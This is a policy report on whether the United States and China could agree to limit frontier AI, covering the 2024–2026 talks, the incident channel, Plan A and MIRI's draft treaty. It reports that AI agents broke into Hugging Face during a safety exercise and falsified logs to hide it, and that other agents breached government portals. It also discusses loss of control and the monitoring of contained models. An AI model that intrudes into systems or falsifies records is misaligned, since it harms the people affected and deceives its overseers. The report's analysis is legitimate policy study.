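# Could the United States and China Reach an Agreement on Frontier AI, and Would It Hold?

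## What the two governments have agreed so far, and what a strict agreement would add

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2024 their governments have talked, with long gaps, about the dangers of those systems. By late November 2026 the talks had produced a shared position on nuclear weapons, an official dialogue, and a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has promised the other that it will develop less AI or develop it more slowly. A strict agreement would limit or halt work on the most capable systems in both countries and let each country check that the other was complying.

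### What an agreement would have to govern

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces the next ones. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, analyse documents and plan tasks, whereas older systems did one job each. Private companies do most frontier AI work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Superintelligence, which is further off, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. President Donald Trump's administration has adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its word for AI in general, so an American official's remark about SI may be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

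An AI model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values, often hundreds of billions, called weights. To train it, a company runs it on an enormous body of text and other data and corrects the weights little by little until the output is good. The finished weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training a model and serving it to customers both take compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. Algorithms are the methods researchers use to design and train models. A better algorithm can produce an equally good model with fewer chips, and an engineer can memorise an algorithm and carry it out of the building, whereas nobody can memorise a model's weights.

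Verification lets each side check that the other is keeping its promises without having to trust it. How well it could work depends on what is being checked. A large data centre is a big building with a heavy power supply, so satellites can photograph it and inspectors can walk through it and count the chips. But a chip count does not show what the chips are being used for, and machines that answer customers' questions today can train a more capable model tomorrow. To find out, an inspector may have to examine the work itself, and may learn algorithms that each country would rather keep from the other. Copied model weights are even harder to trace because they fit on a few storage drives. Much of the argument over a strict agreement is about how to inspect enough without revealing too much, and nothing the two governments have agreed so far has forced them to address that problem.

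### Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Each government published its own summary, and the talks produced no joint statement, project or rule. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a post on the technology policy blog Geopolitechs, both governments called the discussion "constructive" in their summaries, but the Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector, including chip export controls.

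The delegations were also there for somewhat different reasons. Beijing put the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, with the technical ministries in support. On Geopolitechs' reading, it treated AI much as it had once treated climate change, as a subject that could help steady the whole relationship. Washington's delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department and included officials who worked on AI safety and sensitive technology. Beijing wanted the United Nations to be central to global AI rules, which Washington did not endorse. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) judge that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they urge both governments to send delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

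Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and the White House announced that both sides affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs counts this as the first time the two countries confirmed, at leader level and in formal political language, that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. It is still the clearest limit on AI that the two leaders have agreed on. It was also an easy one to accept, because neither government was publicly proposing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the announced sentence does not define control or provide a way to check it.

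Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that the two governments had held no formal AI dialogue since Geneva, while accidents involving frontier systems were growing more frequent. After Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the talks, and the two governments' dealings on AI were mostly about chips.

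The revival came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both discussed it in television interviews, which Geopolitechs reprinted. Asked about guardrails, Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other", but said a few sentences later that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Beijing could easily share that aim. The South China Morning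 Post, in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), described both governments as worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

Each side described the other as the weaker party. Bessent introduced the talks by saying that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". In July, Chinese state media and commentators said that the United States had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

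### The incidents of 2026

The danger under discussion became more concrete between the May summit and the next one, as reports emerged of break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software and the internet as a person would. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters account carried by VOA, the American public broadcaster. VOA added that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that OpenAI's agents also got into US government websites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed.

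Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue in May, but these incidents seem to have supplied its first practical item. In May, Bessent had talked about models leaking to non-state actors and about the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model. By September he was listing uncontrolled agents alongside cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks that called for a formal means of communication, as the Arabic news site Arab48 reported in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). An agent that strays into a hospital or ministry network across the Pacific can look exactly like a deliberate attack, so the government whose company lost control of it has an interest in explaining quickly.

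### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Trade negotiators handled the preparation. China Daily reported that the AI discussions were part of that month's economic and trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), and Berkowitz reported for Axios that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump lowered expectations before the visit, writing that SI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi said that the development of AI must be "always under human control". Khaleej Times reported both remarks (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

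Both governments then published what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
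| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
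| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the name, the AI passages match so closely that the negotiators had probably agreed on the wording. AI is seventh of eight items in the Chinese list, between cooperation against narcotics and the lease of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Xinhua added below the list that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though an AI accident that affected military systems would presumably require both.

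The two governments disagreed only mildly over the name. Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's Foreign Ministry answered that it "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Mint, in *US-China AI hotline?*, reasonably read this as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account. Since the administration uses SI for AI in general, the two texts probably have the same scope today. The difference could matter later if the parties wrote duties into such a text, because a government that wanted to escape a duty could argue that a given model was AI but not yet superintelligence, or the reverse.

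In September, the two governments had agreed to build a channel but had not worked out most of the details, and those gaps matter more than the label. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Arab48 noted that the American document also did not say how the channel would operate or which agencies would run it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

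### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the next step on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which drew on the text the Treasury released. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, gives more of the passage on AI. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The testing exchange went beyond the September texts, but it was only one side's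 expectation, and in the same speech Bessent warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit and days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but conceded that "we have to watch it". According to the Chinese account, Xi called for a joint effort to prevent AI's security risks and ensure that it "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes that phrase from Xinhua.

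Bessent gave a stronger version the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" when SI makes military decisions, and that SI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second commitment is narrower than the first, because a drone's choice of a single target is a military decision, but few commanders would call it a major military action. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the 2024 nuclear statement used, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved.

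The Chinese readout concerns AI as a whole and records what Xi urged, whereas Bessent claimed that the two presidents had agreed. The passages on AI that Veja and the Romanian site HotNews.ro, in *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, took from the readout don't mention weapons or military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the talks. The two accounts are compatible, and Bessent's is consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. But because the military promise rests on one official's television interview, neither government has a text it could hold the other to.

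Trump himself spoke more warmly of rules after the summit. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, he announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference and told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". The newspaper asked the White House for more information about the agreement but had received no answer by publication. It is hard to know how much weight to give these remarks, because Trump had rejected "globalist regulation" a day or two earlier.

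Public sources do not establish whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Before the summit, VOA reported that the next round would probably fall around or during the APEC meeting. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" in the September text as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place as planned, but in an hour that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. On the day of the summit, Veja still expected the two sides to settle the details of the incident channel in the following days. Neither Reuters' report on Bessent's return nor VOA's story the following week mentions a separate meeting of officials on AI, an agreed list of incidents, or a working channel.

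Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, lists only trade issues for that meeting: the final tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. AI may well come up, as it has at each of their meetings this year, but the report mentions no AI document to be signed.

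### A ladder of possible agreements

The possible agreements form a rough ladder. Each step up asks the two governments to give up more, and to show each other more.

1. An incident channel. Each government warns the other when an AI system causes serious harm across the border, or may be about to. Companies go on developing AI as before, and neither government can be sure that the other reports everything.
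2. Shared tests and red lines. The two sides exchange methods for testing models before release and name uses that both rule out, such as letting a machine order a nuclear strike. Development continues at full speed, and each side largely takes the other's word.
3. Mutual pacing. Both countries slow down. They might hold every training run below an agreed amount of compute, for instance, or start on a more capable model only after the current one has passed agreed tests. Each would need to know roughly what compute the other has and how it uses it.
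4. A verified halt. Both countries stop developing models more capable than the ones they have, and open enough of their data centres and research for each to confirm that the other has stopped.

The incident channel and the shared tests are narrow safeguards that do not limit the pace of development. A strict agreement begins with mutual limits on that pace, provided each side can check the other, and ends with the halt.

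By late November 2026 the two governments had reached the first rung on paper. They had agreed to create a channel, but no public record shows it working. They also have parts of the second rung. The 2024 nuclear statement is a narrow red line. The military understanding from Shenzhen would be a broader one if Beijing put it in writing, and Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods. No text the two governments have agreed covers pacing or a halt. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

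The step from the second rung to the third is larger than it looks. If Beijing fails to report an incident, or Washington keeps a testing method to itself, the other side loses some information but is otherwise about where it was before. Under mutual pacing, a government that keeps its word while the other cheats could fall behind in a technology that both regard as decisive, so neither has much reason to begin until it can check what the other is doing in its data centres.

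## The case that a strict agreement serves both countries

The fear of falling behind makes a strict agreement hard to start, but supporters also see it as a reason to have one. It pushes both countries to move faster than either would choose to alone, and an agreement that each side could verify would remove that pressure. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* presents the idea as an arms control deal that would let both countries make sure their systems are safe "without having to worry about the other one cutting corners and racing ahead".

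Supporters most fear losing control of an AI system more capable than its makers. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a superintelligence. If supporters are right, a badly aligned one would threaten people in both countries whichever country built it, so the country that built it first could gain nothing from doing so.

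The case for a strict agreement rests on the assumption that superintelligence could arrive within years. Someone who thinks it is remote or impossible has little reason to accept the bargain. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI commentator Zvi says that such people should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, though he thinks they are wrong. He takes the plan seriously but does not endorse it.

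### Plan A, from 2027 to 2040

The most detailed version comes from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the nonprofit released the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" on 9 July 2026, with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". The scenario runs year by year, like a forecast, but the project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction.

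Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the scenario assumes the American government chooses wisely. Every other government has to behave as the authors believe it really would, and tries to thwart the United States when it has an incentive to. The authors therefore had to argue that China would consent, but could assume that the United States would.

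In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and by 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. Several shocks like the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model persuade Washington that events are getting out of hand. Without intervention, the companies would reach superintelligence in 2030. Advisers still warn that if only the United States slows down, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. In 2029 the new president proposes joint regulation to Beijing, and Beijing agrees.

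Each country then declares its compute. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors from both sides can follow new chips from the production line to licensed buyers. Older chips are harder to find, but most are in very large data centres, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. The authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them. The chips go into licensed data centres, which the other side may audit and which will have monitoring equipment. Engineers still have to finish developing that equipment, which Astral Codex Ten estimates will take one to two years.

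In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world stops training new models while the inspectors get started. Companies may keep running their existing models, so at this stage a monitor only has to check that the chips are serving customers and not training anything. Training resumes under joint rules after a long period of negotiation. Companies must then publish their algorithms, but not their model weights, under a policy called total research transparency. If one country dislikes something it sees in the other's research, the two discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

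Under a strict agreement, the two governments would set a ceiling on how capable new models may be from the early 2030s, and raise it together. Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would still train models and sell them worldwide. Other countries would accept the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth. New data centres would be built where the rival country could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so that neither side could use the extra computers to race to build more capable AI.

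In the mid-2030s both countries pause again, at models about as good as the best human experts. They stop at that level because, according to the paper, people could still contain such models even if alignment had partly failed. The models would work inside guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and human monitors would review anything suspicious. Vast numbers of them would spend the following years on alignment research.

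People would still see rapid economic change under a strict agreement. The summary published with *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, projects economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33. It also projects that only 8% of Americans will still be working by 2036–37, with a state dividend supporting the rest. Zvi finds the economic projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would remain viable with much slower growth.

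Development restarts in 2040, once researchers are very sure that the models are aligned. The governments first give those models the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of day-to-day policy. Superintelligence soon follows. Astral Codex Ten treats the quick restart as a storytelling choice and supports waiting until 2100 if the aligned models advise it.

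In its last stage, Plan A has an AI system that can refuse a president's order to launch nuclear weapons, which would be very hard to reconcile with the 2024 Lima statement on human control of those weapons. Neither government would have to accept that stage in 2029 to begin the slowdown, but an official in Beijing or Washington who reads the whole plan may well object to it.

### MIRI's draft agreement

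The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, published its own draft agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. Under their proposal, people could keep using today's models.

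The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

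Nobody could keep more computing power than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden group of sixteen would reach the lower threshold in about a week, but would have to run without interruption for roughly two years to reach the upper one. The rule therefore does more to prevent forbidden runs than to catch small unapproved ones.

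Better algorithms would weaken a limit on training, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, along with research that would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce the ban partly by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans and lose access to chips, and the coalition could disrupt a forbidden project if it had to.

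Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Plan A and MIRI's draft would track chips in mostly the same way, but they would use the time gained differently. Plan A relies on more capable models to help solve alignment, and requires companies to publish their research so that everyone can judge its dangers. MIRI's draft stops models from improving and outlaws much of that research. It keeps a verified halt, the strictest kind of agreement, in place throughout, while Plan A has one at the start and another in the mid-2030s, with mutual pacing in between.

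In comments reproduced by Zvi, Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people using AI to help with alignment work would settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He hopes the attempt would frighten leaders into a full shutdown.

Plan A puts more weight on the risk that a long halt would break down, or that someone would build superintelligence in secret before it ended. The disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because Plan A also says that a reader who expects the deal to last, and sees little safety benefit in better models, should prefer the shutdown. In the comments under the announcement, an AI Futures Project author wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

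### Why Beijing might agree

Plan A could not assume China's consent, so it had to explain why an agreement would serve China's own interest. The argument, which Kokotajlo has developed in interviews, has four premises.

1. China is behind and will fall further behind. In the scenario's 2029 the United States has better models and far more compute, and the extra compute widens its lead.
2. A rival's superintelligence would threaten the Chinese state. Its owner might use it to undermine Beijing's rule or to win a war.
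3. A slowdown gives China time. American companies stop short of superintelligence, and both countries move forward under the same ceiling.
4. Shared research narrows the gap. Once American companies publish their algorithms, Chinese companies can use them.

If all four hold, Beijing does better by signing than by continuing a race it expects to lose. Astral Codex Ten calls this an "enforced tie", which is a good result for the side that is losing. China's leaders wouldn't need to trust Washington or share Kokotajlo's fear of losing control of AI. Even a government that cared only about relative power could accept the agreement if it could check American compliance.

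The case for a strict agreement requires China's leaders to believe that they are behind, and that being a few months behind could be fatal. Kokotajlo expects them to come to believe this. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. He said that governments would eventually see a rival's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence.

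A detailed review of the plan, posted on an online forum, argued that this assumes Beijing will adopt the worldview behind the plan. The reviewer put the American lead in models at about eight months, but noted that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. China is so confident of its rise that it may not feel it needs one of the most intrusive deals in history to save itself.

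One of the plan's authors conceded much of this in reply, agreeing that the argument that a deal serves China's interest would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the author added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind always has the most to gain. This answer is fair but awkward, because it leaves only one willing party at any given time, and an agreement needs two. The best time to reach one may be when neither side is sure who is ahead.

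Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer "a less capable but sovereign AI ecosystem" to one that foreign inspectors could examine. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as part of its own security. If so, Beijing would want a slowdown but be put off by the openness that came with it.

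### What Washington would give up

Friedman's main objection is that Washington is least likely to make the concessions meant to attract Beijing to Plan A, which are access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. A deal requires terms that both sides prefer to no deal, and better inspections cannot create such terms if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

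Kokotajlo has addressed this kind of objection in interviews, though without naming Friedman's essay. In highlights that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published from the July podcast, he compares the deal to nuclear arms control, in which a leading power restrained itself to get an agreement. He thinks Americans have even more reason to restrain themselves on AI. Nuclear weapons are unlikely to go off by accident and are of little use in domestic politics, but he believes that AI built in a race would more likely than not turn on its makers. If it did obey, a president or company chief could use it to take over the country. So the deal would protect Americans from American AI as well as from China's, and it would mainly hurt people who expect to control the technology.

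A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of that danger. Let a future in which America keeps its lead and avoids catastrophe be worth 1 to a president, and a catastrophe 0. A safe future in which America shares the frontier with China is worth *s*, somewhere in between. Suppose that a race, which America would win, carries a chance *r* of catastrophe, and the deal carries a chance *d*. The president should prefer the deal when

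(1 − *d*) × *s* > 1 − *r*.

Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and more than a 50% chance of losing control of AI in a race. On those figures, the deal is the better choice if a shared frontier is worth at least about 0.59 times as much as winning the race safely. A president who put the danger of racing at 10% would refuse even a deal they expected to remove that danger completely, unless a shared frontier was worth more than 0.9 times as much as winning safely. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, which implies that they value a shared frontier almost as much as winning safely.

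Friedman's objection therefore holds if the president thinks the danger is modest and the lead is very valuable, but it is much weaker if the president has come to fear what American companies are building. Plan A assumes that a president with that fear will be in office by 2029, so it isn't evidence that Washington would agree.

Even a frightened president could not deliver the deal alone. Friedman notes that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, the courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He says the plan assumes that America can command industry as China does and that China is as open to audit as America. *Additional research for Plan A* seems to recognise at least the American problem, since it lists American domestic governance among the subjects that need more work.

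### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, recorded on 3 August 2026, he said he might regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks Washington should introduce serious rules of its own and then invite Beijing to match them. He said that many Americans want such rules whatever China does, and that an offer to China would be more likely to succeed if a good version of the system were already running at home.

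His early measures are more modest than a treaty. Washington could require companies to use, say, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research, track where chips go, and protect whistleblowers. Congress could pass most of these measures without China's agreement.

The usual objection to the United States slowing down first is that China would overtake it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Both could be right, since a Chinese company might take half a year to catch up and then advance more slowly because it had no one ahead to learn from. How much it would slow down is a guess, and the case for going first depends heavily on it.

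Going first would also weaken the offer to Beijing a little, because China would get some extra time before it had promised anything and would have less to gain by signing. But a government that had already restrained its own companies could show Beijing a working system, and could more easily deny that the proposal was a trick to hold China back.

Such restraint has some support inside the companies. In July 2026, after Plan A came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the signers wanted governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate with other governments in using it. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the letter, which he found very encouraging. It should also have surprised him, since the scenario predicts strong opposition from the leading companies. But a company gives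 up little by supporting a power that the government does not yet have, whereas Plan A would require it to publish its algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets.

### Who decides what is allowed

If both governments signed, they would still have to decide repeatedly which training methods were too dangerous and when to raise the ceiling. The forum reviewer's first objection was that Plan A has no procedure for this. Plan A explains at length how each side would see the other's chips and could destroy the other's data centres, but it says very little about how they would settle a dispute before resorting to such an attack. In the scenario, a practice is out of bounds if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

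The reviewer thought this would discourage governments from signing. Countries usually make agreements so that not every dispute is decided by power, as with the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. Under Plan A, a failed negotiation could end with each country losing a growing part of its economy. The evidence would also often be unclear. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous. There is also no obvious way to break a tie, because any tiebreaker that suited Washington would probably alarm Beijing.

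The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately kept it loose. The team would gladly adopt a better design for the institution, the author said, but even without one, two governments that could see each other's research and handled disputes case by case would be better off than they are today. The reviewer answered that the lack of structure was itself an obstacle to getting the plan adopted.

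In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox excerpted, Kokotajlo compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. He envisions hundreds of Chinese and American officials staying in similar contact and settling problems as they came up. The wartime alliance shows that governments can work closely together without trust. But it had an enemy that nobody could deny, and it ended soon after that enemy was defeated. If American and Chinese officials disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, they would be disagreeing about whether they faced a common threat at all.

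MIRI's draft goes further, with written thresholds and a council that can change them. A council led by two rivals can deadlock too, but under a halt, deadlock leaves the existing limits in force, and no one may train a larger model until both sides agree. Under Plan A the ceiling is supposed to rise, so a country that wanted a higher ceiling would have good reason to see the other's refusal as an attempt to hold it back. Plan A could be partly repaired with a rule that the ceiling stays where it is until both governments agree to move it. That would give each a veto over the other's progress, which may be the hardest term for the leading country to accept.

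## The case for narrow safeguards only

Supporters of narrow safeguards think Washington and Beijing can warn each other of accidents, compare ways of testing models and rule out a few uses that neither wants. They do not expect either government to give the other a veto over how far or how fast its own AI develops, and their proposals do not require it. Most of them are American policy researchers and former officials, and some have negotiated with Chinese officials.

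### Talks without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They reject both the ambition and the form of an arms control negotiation, in which each side accepts a limit because the other does. Under their proposal, neither side would give anything up in return. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the exchanges had restored a minimum of trust.

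Advocates of narrow safeguards take the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons as their model. They argue that each government already wanted humans to control those weapons for its own reasons, so the diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to say so. Such a promise needs no inspectors, because neither side expects to gain by breaking it, but it can cover only what both governments would do anyway. An agreement to slow frontier AI would be different, because each government would want to know that the other was slowing too.

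Advocates of narrow safeguards also want to keep chips out of the talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. His colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects such a trade to fail because safety problems keep changing, and a government that worked on them only as a concession would do so half-heartedly. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, which depend on sustained effort, but less so for a ceiling on compute, which a company can obey grudgingly as long as someone can measure what it uses.

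Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the dangers of its own AI because it believes its security requires that, whatever the other does. The most important decisions are domestic, but talks would help each side make its AI safer. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading human control, while Chinese officials have four years' practice registering and testing models under mandatory rules. Some of this knowledge could also make a rival's models more capable. Sheehan would accept a small increase. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he argues, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

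Talks could also build what Sheehan calls confidence, by which he means trust that the other side understands a danger, not trust in its intentions. The Americans cannot take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a risk, but a detailed conversation often shows whether those officials have thought hard about it. This is a much lower standard than verification. Sheehan concedes that understanding a danger doesn't guarantee action, and officials who understand it can still have orders to accept the risk. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and says the approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

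### McGuire's proposal and his forecast

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, once wanted more than narrow safeguards. Before he worked on chips, he was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia nuclear arms control, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him proposing safety agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wanted tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible. It is hard to see why Beijing would sign an agreement on those terms, though Washington could easily like them.

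McGuire seems to have seen the difficulty himself. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), he argued in an article published on 10 May, before the Beijing summit, that China's AI priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States, and much less from fear of what terrorists or criminals might do with a model. After the September summit, he said its results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. His reason, as VOA reported it, was that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects to catch up will not want limits that might preserve its rival's lead, and the country ahead sees no need to share. CBS News reported that Trump said much the same after the summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

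So McGuire had proposed what he wanted, and his later remark described what he expected to get. Plan A relies on China to sign because it is behind, but in McGuire's account Beijing would also have to lose hope of closing the gap. That could happen by 2029, as the scenario assumes, but he doesn't suggest that it has happened yet.

### An incident channel, step by step

The incident channel is the narrow safeguard closest to existing, and a hypothetical accident shows what it would need. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that gets onto the internet and disables a Chengdu hospital's computers. Doctors lose patient records and surgeons postpone operations. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in the United States, but they cannot tell from the traffic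 alone whether a company lost control of its software or an intelligence agency ordered an attack.

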